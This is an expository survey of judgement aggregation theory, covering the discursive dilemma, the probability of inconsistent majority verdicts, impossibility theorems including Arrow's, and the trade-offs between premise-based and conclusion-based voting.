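People who discuss a question before voting may come to agree on what is at issue, even if they still disagree about the answer. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested a version of this idea with data from Deliberative Polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. The test concerned *single-peaked* preferences, which means that the options can be put in one left-to-right order such that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. When preferences are single-peaked, majorities cannot rank the options in a circle, as they do in Condorcet's example.

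The participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked after deliberation than before. According to the abstract of the published version, the change was larger on less salient issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The change was not just a result of greater agreement about the answer.

Single-peaked preferences are value-restricted, so this finding is some evidence that discussion can help keep majorities consistent. It bears less directly on courts and committees, because the study examined preferences among options rather than judgements on logically connected propositions. Comparing opinions before and after a discussion also can't show by itself that the discussion caused the change. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) are more sceptical. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, they argue from computational work that rational deliberation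 does not always improve group preferences.

### How often random opinions produce an inconsistency

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates how likely an inconsistent verdict is when a group votes on p, q and "p and q". Each member accepts both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. List assumes that the probabilities of these four combinations are the same for every member and that members' opinions are independent. In a group of odd size, the verdict is inconsistent exactly when p and q each have a majority but fewer than half the members accept both.

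Suppose first that the four combinations are equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. Three judges then have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely profiles. In an inconsistent profile, p and q each get at least two votes, but at most one judge accepts both. If no judge accepted both, each would cast at most one vote for p or q, giving at most three of the four votes needed. So exactly one judge accepts both, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. This is the standard profile or a rearrangement of it. Three judges can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability of an inconsistent profile is 6/64, or about 9.4 per cent.

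For any odd number of members, p wins a majority with probability 1/2, and so does q. The two results are independent, because under impartial culture a member's view of p gives no clue to the same member's view of q. Both propositions therefore win with probability 1/4. The verdict is then inconsistent unless more than half the members accept both, so

P(inconsistency) = 1/4 − P(more than half the members accept both p and q).

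For three judges, the last term is 10/64, which again gives 6/64. In a large group, about a quarter of the members accept both propositions, so the chance that more than half do becomes negligible. The probability of inconsistency therefore tends to 1/4. It is 21.6 per cent for 11 members and 24.9 per cent for 31.

The combinations need not be equally likely. If each member accepts both propositions with probability a, only p with probability b and only q with probability c, three judges produce an inconsistency with probability 6abc. This is at most 2/9, when a, b and c are all 1/3. Some of List's results show that small changes in the probabilities can matter far more in larger groups. The table gives the probability of an inconsistent verdict, rounded to the nearest per cent.

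| Both / only p / only q / neither (%) | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10 | 24 | 34 | 54 |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10 | 21 | 24 | 19 |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12 | 36 | 58 | 74 |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12 | 34 | 42 | 26 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22 | 62 | over 99 | over 99 |

As a group grows, the share of members who hold each combination of views approaches the probability of that combination. The chance of inconsistency tends to 1 if a + b and a + c are both above 1/2 and a is below 1/2, because shares in these ranges produce an inconsistent verdict. It tends to 0 if any of the three inequalities is reversed. This is why the rows with a at 49 and 51 per cent are almost the same for a small court but very different for 1,001 members.

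The limit of 1/4 also depends on which outcomes one treats as equally likely. In *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, the 2005 version of the same work, List also considers *impartial anonymous culture*, which assumes that all tallies of how many judges hold each of the four combinations are equally likely. Three judges have 20 possible tallies and only one is inconsistent, so the probability falls to 1/20. For large groups the limit falls to 1/8. By symmetry, p and q still both win in a quarter of the tallies, but in about an eighth of all tallies more than half the members accept both, which leaves about an eighth inconsistent.

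List next supposes that p and q have right answers, and that each member judges each proposition correctly with probability x, independently of the other. If both propositions are true, a is x², while a + b and a + c are both x. The chance of inconsistency therefore tends to 1 as the group grows if x is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.71), and to 0 if x is higher. If either proposition is false and x is above 0.5, a large group will almost certainly reject it, so the chance of inconsistency tends to 0. With ten true propositions and their conjunction, members need to be right about each proposition more than 93 per cent of the time to avoid an almost certain inconsistency. By contrast, List finds that the chance of one of Condorcet's circles tends to 0 as the electorate grows if voters are even slightly more likely to favour the best of three options than either of the others.

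These results about competence assume that a member's views of p and q are independent. If people who accept p also tend to accept q, few accept just one of them, and inconsistencies are much rarer. Suppose each of three judges has a 40 per cent chance of accepting both, 40 per cent of accepting neither, and 10 per cent each of accepting only p or only q. The formula 6abc then gives a 2.4 per cent chance of inconsistency, about a quarter of the figure under impartial culture. If everyone accepts both or neither, an inconsistency is impossible.

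### Evidence from real votes

The rates in these models are not estimates for real groups, because judges on the same court hear the same evidence, talk to one another and often share a legal outlook, so their opinions are neither random nor independent. Official records may also omit inconsistencies. A court that votes only on the reasons, or only on the outcome, never announces contradictory verdicts, even if its judges' opinions form the standard profile. To count such cases, a researcher would have to work out each judge's view of each issue from the written opinions, which may leave gaps, as Justice Souter's did in *Arizona v. Fulminante*. That case shows that the pattern can occur in a real court, but scholars discuss it because it is unusual, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

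List's evidence on large electorates is a 1997 study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. The voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of the voters in the sample had chosen that combination. List reasons that if the voters had also been asked whether to adopt exactly this combination, a majority would presumably have said no, and the four results would have been inconsistent. List calls this evidence anecdotal. It comes from a single ballot, and Californians never voted on the combination itself.

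## Impossibility theorems for rules other than majority

List and Pettit proved that on the agenda of the standard profile, no rule for turning members' judgements into group judgements can treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always give complete and consistent judgements. Majority rule fails the last requirement because its verdicts can be inconsistent. Later authors weakened the requirements of equal treatment and found that on agendas with enough logical connections, a group can meet even the weaker requirements only by letting one member decide everything.

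### List and Pettit's theorem

An *aggregation rule* assigns a group judgement set to each profile. List and Pettit consider rules that meet four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile in which each member's judgement set is complete and consistent.
- *Complete and consistent output*: the group's judgement set is always complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap judgement sets with one another.
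- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

When a group has an odd number of members, majority rule meets all four of these conditions except consistency. The theorem is that no rule meets all four if the group has at least two members and its agenda contains p, q, "p and q" and their negations.

The proof uses the fact that under systematicity the group's judgement on a proposition can depend only on which members support it, and under anonymity only on how many do. The group must therefore judge two propositions the same way if they have equally many supporters. Suppose that n members, where n is odd and at least three, vote as follows.

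| Number of members | p | q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | accept | accept | reject |
| 1 | accept | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | accept |
| (n − 3)/2 | reject | reject | accept |
| Supporters | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

The propositions p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) have equally many supporters, so the group accepts all of them or none. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is accepting none, because completeness then requires the group to accept ¬p, ¬q and p ∧ q. With three members, this is the standard profile. With seven, the rows contain three, one, one and two members, and each proposition has four supporters.

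If n is even, let half the members accept p and the other half reject it. Then p and ¬p have the same number of supporters, so the group accepts either both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

The proof does not assume that extra votes help a proposition, so it also covers unusual rules, such as one under which a group of three accepts a proposition when an odd number of its members do. This rule always accepts exactly one of a proposition and its negation. But in the standard profile p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) have two supporters each, so the group rejects all three and accepts ¬p, ¬q and p ∧ q, which are inconsistent.

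Real people are often less consistent than the theorem assumes, but List and Pettit point out that this doesn't weaken the result. A rule that fails for perfectly consistent members will also fail if it has to handle inconsistent ones too.

List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and anonymity "compelling", but they admit that systematicity is demanding. Under systematicity, a court could not require more votes for a finding of guilt than for a point of procedure.

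Giving up anonymity while keeping systematicity achieves little. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, prove that only two kinds of rule remain on this agenda and many others. In a *dictatorship*, the group always adopts the judgement set of one member. In an *inverse dictatorship*, it always adopts the negations of that member's judgements. An inverse dictatorship can't work on the agenda of the standard profile, because if judge 2 were the inverse dictator, the court would accept the inconsistent set ¬p, q and p ∧ q.

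### Independence and unanimity

*Independence* requires the group's view of a proposition to depend only on members' views of that proposition. It is weaker than systematicity because it allows the group to use different rules for different propositions, such as a simple majority for p and two thirds for q. *Unanimity* requires the group to accept any proposition that all its members accept.

If these two conditions replace anonymity and systematicity, a group can handle the agenda of the standard profile without a dictator. It can use the quotas found earlier for this agenda, accepting p, q or "p and q" only when every member does, and otherwise accepting the negation. Dokow and Holzman (2010) show in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* that the only other rules that meet the conditions work in the same way but count only some members' judgements.

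This solution depends on the agenda being small. Suppose the group also votes on "p or q", one member accepts p but not q, and the rest accept q but not p. Everyone accepts "p or q", so the group does too, but it rejects both p and q. Dokow and Holzman prove that on this larger agenda, every rule that meets the conditions is a dictatorship.

They also observe that a group can always avoid dictatorship if it votes on just two unconnected premises and a conclusion that depends on them. They suggest this may be why List and Pettit, who started from such cases, needed stronger conditions to prove an impossibility.

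### Agendas that leave only a dictator

The general theorem applies to groups of at least three members and finite agendas without logical truths or contradictions. On such an agenda, every rule that satisfies universal domain, complete and consistent output, independence and unanimity is a dictatorship if and only if the agenda is path-connected and pair-negatable.

One proposition *conditionally entails* another if the first, combined with other propositions on the agenda, entails the second. These added propositions must be consistent with the first and must not entail the second by themselves. For example, p conditionally entails "p and q" because p entails it when combined with q. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from each proposition to every other, including its own negation.

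The agenda of p, q and p ∧ q isn't path-connected. Chains lead from p to p ∧ q, and from p to ¬q with the help of ¬(p ∧ q). But no chain leads from a negated proposition to an unnegated one, because ¬p, ¬q and ¬(p ∧ q) can be true together and none of them helps to establish p, q or p ∧ q. This is why the group can safely treat "no" as its default answer. Adding p ∨ q to the agenda creates such a chain, since ¬p and p ∨ q together entail q.

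An agenda is *pair-negatable* if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are replaced by their negations. The set {¬p, p ∧ q} is an example, since {p, ¬(p ∧ q)} is consistent. The agenda of p, q and p ↔ q ("p if and only if q") is not pair-negatable. Its minimally inconsistent sets of three include {p, q, ¬(p ↔ q)}, and negating any two members of this set gives another inconsistent set, such as {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p ↔ q)}.

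On that agenda, a group of three consistent members reaches consistent judgements if it accepts each proposition exactly when an odd number of members do. Each member accepts one or three of the propositions p, q and p ↔ q. The total number of votes for them is therefore odd, so an odd number of the propositions have odd support. The group thus accepts one or three of them, and any such combination is consistent.

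This alternative to dictatorship is unattractive, as Dokow and Holzman acknowledge. In the earlier example about weapons of mass destruction, one member of the government believes that the country has them, two believe that action is right, and two accept the biconditional. By the odd-number rule, the government concludes that the country has weapons, that action is wrong, and that the biconditional is false. These conclusions are consistent, but the majority disagrees with all three. If a second member also believed that the country has weapons, the group's answer to that question would change from yes to no.

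The table shows which rules meet the conditions on several agendas.

| Questions on the agenda | Path-connected? | Pair-negatable? | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q (unconnected) | no | no | many, including majority rule for odd groups |
| p, q, "p and q" | no | yes | chosen members must all agree to a "yes" |
| p, q, "p if and only if q" | yes | no | an odd number of chosen members must say "yes" |
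| p, q, "p and q", "p or q" | yes | yes | dictatorship |
| rankings of three or more options | yes | yes | dictatorship |

In the second and third rows, a rule that chooses just one member is a dictatorship.

Nehring and Puppe proved an earlier version of the theorem for *monotone* rules, under which an extra vote for a proposition never turns the group against it. Monotonicity excludes odd-number rules, so path-connectedness alone is then enough to force dictatorship. Dietrich and List dropped monotonicity and proved that an agenda with both properties allows only dictatorships. Dokow and Holzman independently proved the same result and also showed that any agenda missing one or both properties allows some other rule.

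### Why one member ends up deciding

The proof takes a rule that meets the theorem's conditions on a path-connected, pair-negatable agenda and considers its *winning coalitions*. A set of members is a winning coalition if the group accepts a proposition whenever everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Under majority rule, the winning coalitions are the sets that contain more than half the members.

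The same coalitions win for every proposition. Suppose coalition C wins for φ, and φ together with some other propositions entails ψ. Consider a profile in which everyone accepts those other propositions, the members of C accept both φ and ψ, and everyone else rejects both. The group accepts the other propositions by unanimity and φ because C supports it. It must then accept ψ, which only C supports, so C wins for ψ too. Chains of such entailments connect all the propositions on the agenda.

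If one coalition accepts φ and the rest of the group accepts ¬φ, the group must accept exactly one of the two, so exactly one side wins.

A winning coalition still wins if it gains members. Suppose S wins but a larger coalition T, which includes S, does not. The people outside T then form a winning coalition. Take a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when φ₁ and φ₂ are replaced by their negations. Let the members of S reject only φ₂ from this set, let the people outside T reject only φ₁, and let the members of T outside S reject both. The group accepts φ₁ because S supports it, φ₂ because the people outside T support it, and the rest of the set because everyone does. The group's judgements are then inconsistent, so T must win.

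If coalitions C and D are both winning, so is their overlap. Take a minimally inconsistent set that contains at least three propositions, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. (A path-connected agenda always has such a set. Otherwise every conditional entailment would hold without extra premises, and a chain from φ to ¬φ would make φ a contradiction.) Let the people in both coalitions reject only φ₁, the other members of C only φ₂, and everyone outside C only φ₃. Then exactly the members of C support φ₃, and the supporters of φ₂ include all of D, so the group accepts both. Everyone accepts the rest of the set apart from φ₁, so the group does too. To stay consistent, the group must reject φ₁, which only the people in the overlap reject.

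Majority rule fails here because, in the standard profile, the majorities for p and q share only judge 1, who can't win a vote alone.

Finally, let M be a winning coalition with as few members as possible. Unanimity ensures that M isn't empty, so it has some member i. If everyone except i formed a winning coalition, its overlap with M would also win and would be smaller than M, which is impossible. So i wins alone, every coalition that includes i wins, and i is a dictator.

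### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's circular majorities are also an inconsistent judgement set. Here xPy means "x is better than y". In the earlier example, the three judges rank the candidates as follows.

| | xPy | yPz | zPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (x, y, z) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Judge 2 (z, x, y) | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Judge 3 (y, z, x) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
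| Majority | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The majority accepts {xPy, yPz, zPx}. Dietrich and List make this a logical contradiction by adding the principles of ranking to the logic. These are transitivity (if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z) and principles ensuring that exactly one of any two options is better. The majority's set is then inconsistent, and minimally so because any two of its propositions fit some ranking.

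An agenda with all such comparisons among three or more options is path-connected. A chain leads, for example, from xPy to its opposite, yPx:

1. xPy entails xPz, with the help of yPz.
2. xPz entails yPz, with the help of yPx.
3. yPz entails yPx, with the help of zPx.

Each step uses different additional premises, so the chain doesn't show that xPy contradicts itself. The agenda is also pair-negatable, since negating the first two members of {xPy, yPz, zPx} gives the ranking z, y, x. Dokow and Holzman's quicker test is to count the complete and consistent judgement sets. If an agenda is not pair-negatable, this number is always a power of two, such as four for the agenda with the biconditional. Three options have six rankings, and six is not a power of two, so the agenda must be pair-negatable.

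The general theorem therefore applies to rankings, where it yields the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. If there are at least three options, every rule that turns members' rankings into a group ranking and meets the four conditions is a dictatorship. Independence here means that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each member ranks these two options. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Unanimity corresponds to the weak Pareto principle, by which the group must prefer x to y if every member does. List and Pettit's theorem does not yield Arrow's result, because it relies on the stronger conditions of anonymity and systematicity.

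The derivation assumes that nobody ranks two options equally. If ties are allowed, Dietrich and List's method gives a slightly weaker theorem than Arrow's, but Dokow and Holzman later recovered Arrow's full theorem by letting members abstain on some questions.

Dietrich and List conclude that preference aggregation is a special case of judgement aggregation. One might object that a preference is more like a desire than a belief about what is better. They reply that xPy could instead mean "x is socially preferred to y", and each member's set could contain the propositions the member desires to be true.

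They doubt that judgement aggregation can usefully be treated as a special case of preference aggregation. The options could not be single propositions, because several propositions can be true at once. If the options were whole judgement sets, each member would have to rank all the possible sets instead of submitting one, and the ranking would not show how the propositions within a set are connected.

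### Dropping the conditions

Every condition of the general theorem is necessary. Without universal domain, the group can use majority rule on profiles with unidimensional alignment. Without consistency, it can use majority rule on any profile, provided there are no ties. Without independence, it can use the premise-based procedure, among others.

Dropping the unanimity requirement helps very little. The group could adopt the same judgement set whatever its members think or, on some agendas, always take the opposite of one member's views, for instance by reversing that person's ranking. If the agenda contains the conjunction of any two of its propositions, according to List and colleagues, the only possible rules are dictatorships and those that always give the same judgement set. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to rules that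 need not respect unanimity, and to questions with more than two possible answers.

Giving up completeness allows the group to leave questions open. If its judgements must still be deductively closed, the only rules that satisfy universal domain, independence and unanimity on path-connected, pair-negatable agendas are *oligarchies*. An oligarchy has a fixed, non-empty set of members, and the group accepts exactly those propositions that all of them accept. List and colleagues credit this theorem to papers by Dietrich and List in 2008 and Dokow and Holzman in 2010. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had found a similar result about preferences decades earlier but did not publish it until 2014.

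If judges 1 and 2 are the oligarchs in the standard profile, the court accepts p and has no view on q or "p and q". Each oligarch can prevent the court from accepting any proposition, and judge 3 has no influence.

Part of the earlier proof shows why only oligarchies remain. Suppose one winning coalition accepts φ, another accepts ψ, and "φ and ψ" is on the agenda. Closure then requires the group to accept "φ and ψ", which only the people in both coalitions support. The overlap of two winning coalitions is therefore also a winning coalition, and so is the overlap of all of them. But without completeness, the group is allowed to accept neither φ nor ¬φ, so this smallest winning coalition can have more than one member.

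List and colleagues add a condition they call *sensitivity* to exclude oligarchies that ignore some members. It requires that, for each member, there is at least one profile in which a change in that member's judgements alone would change the group's. The only oligarchy that satisfies this condition is the one that contains everybody, which is the unanimity rule and gives each member a veto over every proposition.

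This result explains why supervaluationism about vagueness needs a unanimity rule. List and colleagues also prove a mirror image of the theorem, in which the group may accept both a proposition and its negation. Instead of closure, the group must satisfy a parallel condition on rejection: if the negations of the propositions it doesn't accept entail ¬φ, it must not accept φ. The only rule that meets this and the other conditions is to accept whatever at least one member accepts. Under this rule, the court in the standard profile would accept every proposition on the agenda.

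A complete and consistent judgement set satisfies both closure and the parallel condition. A rule that always produced such sets and was sensitive to every member would therefore have to accept a proposition only when every member votes for it, and also whenever any one member does. This is impossible for two or more members, so a rule that guarantees completeness and consistency must depend on the votes of one member only, a dictator.

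These theorems compare what a group would decide in different profiles, which invites the objection that a real group only ever has one. List and colleagues show that oligarchy also follows from a single profile if the agenda contains all conjunctions, the group's judgements are consistent and closed, and any two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer. If the group is infinite, sensitivity still leads to the unanimity rule, but the dictatorship theorem fails. Mathematicians can prove that non-dictatorial rules then exist, but they cannot construct one.

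Having members report degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no judgements does not help either. According to *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023), if the group must turn these degrees of confidence into deductively closed beliefs under similar conditions, oligarchies are the only possible rules on exactly the same agendas.

### One proposition and the word "necessarily"

In the agendas discussed so far, propositions are connected by words such as "and" or by the principles of ranking. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, show that a single variable, p, and one operator, □ ("necessarily"), can be enough. Their agenda contains □p, □□p, □□□p and so on, with their negations. It excludes p itself, because they want to know whether dictatorship still follows when a group makes no plain factual judgements.

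Logicians interpret □ using possible worlds, some of which are accessible from others. The proposition □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it. Nagai and Ono place the worlds in a ring and add a starting world outside it, where the group evaluates its propositions. In one of their examples, the ring has six worlds, numbered 0 to 5. Worlds 0 and 1 are accessible from the starting world, and the only world accessible from each world on the ring is the next one.

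At the starting world, □p is true if p holds at worlds 0 and 1. For □□p to be true, □p must hold at worlds 0 and 1, so p must hold at worlds 1 and 2. Each further □ moves the pair one step round the ring, until the seventh □ returns it to worlds 0 and 1. The infinite list therefore contains only six different propositions.

| Number of □s before p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
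| p must hold at worlds | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 0 |

The propositions are connected because the pairs overlap. If □p and □□□p are true, p holds at worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3, so □□p is also true. The set {□p, □□□p, ¬□□p} is therefore minimally inconsistent, and three judges can use it to recreate the standard profile. One accepts □p, □□p and □□□p, another accepts only □p, and the third accepts only □□□p. The majority then accepts □p and □□□p but rejects □□p.

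Conditional entailments also lead all the way round the ring. If p holds at worlds 1 and 2 and at worlds 5 and 0, then it holds at worlds 0 and 1. So □□p and the proposition with six □s together entail □p. In the same way, each proposition conditionally entails the one before it. Nagai and Ono prove that similar connections exist on larger rings and with longer steps, provided that a step covers less than a third of the ring and repeated steps reach every world. For certain symmetrical rings, they obtain the same result without a separate starting world, using propositions in which □ alternates with ◇ ("possibly").

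They prove that, on all these agendas, a rule with complete and consistent results must be a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity and *positive–negative neutrality*. Under this neutrality condition, if a set of supporters is enough for the group to accept φ, the same set is enough for it to accept ¬φ. The condition is stronger than independence. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, had already derived dictatorship on most standard agendas from a similar condition, which they called unbiasedness.

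Nagai and Ono's theorem would fail with independence alone, because the group could then accept each unnegated proposition if every member does and accept its negation otherwise. To see that the results are consistent, suppose p holds only at the worlds where the unanimously accepted propositions require it. Every unnegated proposition that the group accepts is then true. If the group rejects a proposition, some member also rejects it, and so must think that p fails at a world where the proposition requires it. That member accepts all the unanimously accepted propositions, so none of them requires p at that world. The rejected proposition is therefore false. The modal agendas are thus more like the agenda of p, q and "p and q", where independence and unanimity also allow a default answer of "no", than like Arrow's rankings.

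## Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A group that wants consistent verdicts without a dictator must give up at least one other condition of the impossibility theorems. The premise-based procedure violates independence, while the conclusion-based procedure violates completeness. Both count members' votes equally and never produce a contradiction, so the choice between them depends on what else the group wants from its decisions.

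### What each procedure gives up

Both procedures require the group to divide its agenda into premises and a conclusion. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, considers premises R₁, …, Rₖ and a conclusion C that, by general agreement, is true if and only if all the premises are true. In a variant, C is true if and only if at least one premise is. Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces its judgement on C from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it takes a majority vote on C alone. In the standard profile, with p and q as premises and p ∧ q as the conclusion, the court's judgement set is {p, q, p ∧ q} under the premise-based procedure and {¬(p ∧ q)} under the conclusion-based one.

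The premise-based procedure violates independence because the votes on p and q determine the group's view of p ∧ q. If judge 2 came to reject p as well as q, the court would switch from accepting p ∧ q to rejecting it, although no judge had changed their mind about p ∧ q. The procedure does guarantee a complete and consistent verdict when the group has an odd number of members and the premises are logically independent of one another.

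The procedure can also violate unanimity, as it did in the firm whose three owners all opposed giving up their pay rise. List's example is a vote on whether to protect a natural habitat. Suppose there are three legislators, and one wants to protect it only for its beauty, another only for its rare species, and the third only for the tourists it attracts. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so voting on the reasons leaves the habitat unprotected, although every legislator wants to protect it.

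The conclusion-based procedure leaves the group with no view on the premises, so it can violate deductive closure. If two of three judges accept p ∧ q, the court accepts it but does not accept p, which follows from it.

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004) point out that the premise-based result can depend on which propositions serve as premises. Suppose a job requires French or Spanish, and experience in teaching or management. One member of the hiring committee thinks the candidate has French and teaching experience, another thinks the candidate has Spanish and management experience, and the third thinks the candidate has none of the four qualifications. If the committee votes on each qualification, all four lose by two votes to one and the candidate is rejected. If it votes on the two requirements, both pass by two votes to one and the candidate gets the job. The conclusion-based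 procedure avoids this problem because the committee votes only on the conclusion.

### Public reasons and final views

The main argument for voting on the premises is that it makes the group's reasons public. Pettit defends this as part of deliberative democracy, in which citizens should be able to contest a decision by questioning the reasons for it, which is hard if voters keep those reasons private. A bare majority for a policy might also reflect a passing mood that nobody could justify. List calls the view that groups should decide their reasons collectively the *comprehensive deliberative account*.

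The opposing *minimal liberal account* holds that groups should decide what to do and keep their reasons private. If a legislature declared that it was protecting a habitat out of respect for God's creation, it might offend atheists who would otherwise support the policy. Citizens can also agree that people have inalienable rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from, and List thinks the state would gain little by taking sides. This argument is most convincing when later decisions don't depend on the group's reasons. But a court's reasons guide later cases, and in *Arizona v. Fulminante* Justice Kennedy deferred to colleagues on a premise to give the Arizona court clear instructions.

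Completeness matters for the same reason. A court that has ruled on p and q, and not only on liability, can apply those rulings when either question comes up again instead of having to decide it afresh. But a group that will never face the questions again loses little by leaving them undecided.

Supporters of the conclusion-based procedure can argue that a group should do what most of its members think it should do, all things considered. It seems perverse for the firm to make a sacrifice that all its owners oppose. Opponents can reply that each owner opposes it for a reason that the other two reject. The first, for example, doubts that the guard would work, but the others believe it would. If the owners trust the majority on each factual question, they have no reason left to oppose the sacrifice, but if each trusts only their own judgement, the unanimous "no" should stand.

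### Strategic voting

Suppose the judges in the standard profile vote on the premises but care only about the verdict. Judge 2 accepts p but thinks the defendant is not liable. Judge 2 can prevent a finding of liability by voting against p, which leaves p with only one supporter. Judge 3 can do the same by voting against q. In general, members who care only about the conclusion do best to vote for all the premises if they accept the conclusion and against all of them if they reject it. The outcome is then the same as if the group had voted on the conclusion alone.

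Members have no such opportunity under the conclusion-based procedure, because voting against their own view of the conclusion can only help the other side. But members who care about the premises have no motive to vote insincerely under the premise-based procedure either. Judge 2, for example, believes p and can get the desired verdict only by making the court deny it.

Voting on the conclusion makes a different abuse easier. Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a university department that should grant tenure only for merit in both teaching and research. If the ballot asks only about tenure, a member can ignore teaching or apply a private criterion without anyone noticing. Separate votes on teaching and research at least make each member take a position on teaching, although that position may be insincere.

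A member can manipulate the group's answer to a question if that answer differs from the member's own and the member could move it closer by misreporting some judgement. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that when an agenda lacks the median property, every rule creates such an opportunity in some profile if it satisfies universal domain, completeness, consistency, anonymity and *pairwise neutrality*. Pairwise neutrality means that when the group splits between two judgement sets, the rule favours neither of them because of its content.

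The proof shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must satisfy independence. If the group's answer to one question depends on members' answers to another, a member can sometimes change the group's answer to the first by misreporting their own answer to the second. The other conditions then lead to an impossibility like those in the previous section. The conclusion-based procedure escapes this result only because its verdicts are incomplete. Dietrich and List add that members who could manipulate the vote aren't always tempted to, since they may not know how others will vote or may care about being truthful.

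### Which procedure is more reliable

If the conclusion is a matter of fact, the group can ask which procedure is more likely to get it right. The starting point is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, judge whether a proposition is true, and each is right with the same probability x, independently of the others, where 1/2 < x < 1. The majority is then right with a probability greater than x, and this probability tends to 1 as the group grows.

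Take three judges who are each right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently of one another and of their view of the other premise. A majority is right about a given premise if all three judges are right or exactly two are, so the probability is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Let the conclusion be "p and q", and suppose first that the court votes on the premises.

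- If both premises are true, the court must be right about both, which has probability 0.784² ≈ 0.615.
- If only one is true, the court goes wrong only by accepting both. It must then be right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, so it reaches the right conclusion with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.831.
- If neither is true, the court goes wrong only if it is wrong about both, so the probability is 1 − 0.216² ≈ 0.953.

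When the court votes on the conclusion, a single judge votes correctly with probability v, which is 0.7² = 0.49 if both premises are true, 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 if one is, and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if neither is. The majority is then right with probability v³ + 3v²(1 − v).

| Premises that are true | One judge alone | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| one | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.886 |
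| neither | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.977 |

Whenever a majority accepts "p and q", majorities also accept p and q separately. A court that votes on the premises therefore accepts the conclusion whenever a court that votes on the conclusion would, and in some other cases too. Voting on the premises thus misses fewer true conclusions but accepts more false ones. For a conclusion of the form "p or q", voting on the conclusion has these effects instead.

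Which procedure is right more often depends on how often the premises are true. If each is true with probability 0.8, independently of the other, the premise-based court is right 69.7 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based court 63.3 per cent. If the probability is 0.2, the figures are 90.1 and 92.8 per cent. The two procedures are equally reliable when the probability is about 0.51. These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. A court that thinks it much worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty might prefer to vote on the conclusion even when that makes it wrong more often.

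Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, conclude that the premise-based procedure is usually more reliable. The conclusion-based procedure does best when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are unlikely to be true.

### Being right for the right reasons

A court can reach the right conclusion from wrong judgements on the premises. If p is false and q is true, a court that accepts p and rejects q is wrong about both premises but correctly rejects "p and q". Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also compare how often each procedure gives the right answer for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure does so when the majority vote on every premise is right, and the conclusion-based procedure does so when more than half the members are each right about every premise.

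By this standard, the premise-based procedure is always at least as good as the conclusion-based one. If more than half the members are right about both premises, then more than half are right about each, so the premise-based procedure succeeds whenever the conclusion-based one does. It can also succeed when the conclusion-based one fails, because different majorities may be right about different premises. With three judges and x = 0.7, the probability of success is 0.615 for the premise-based procedure and 0.485 for the conclusion-based one, whichever premises are true.

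The conclusion-based procedure makes up the difference by more often reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. When exactly one premise is true, it does so with probability 0.401, compared with 0.216 for the premise-based procedure. Mistakes about the premises cannot help when both are true, because a judge or court that is wrong about either will wrongly reject the conclusion.

Whether this kind of luck should count depends partly on what the group wants. Pettit wants groups to have knowledge, by which he means true belief that rests on the right reasons, and this favours voting on the premises. Reliabilists, however, define knowledge as true belief produced by a reliable method. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that on this view the conclusion-based procedure may sometimes be the better source of collective knowledge.

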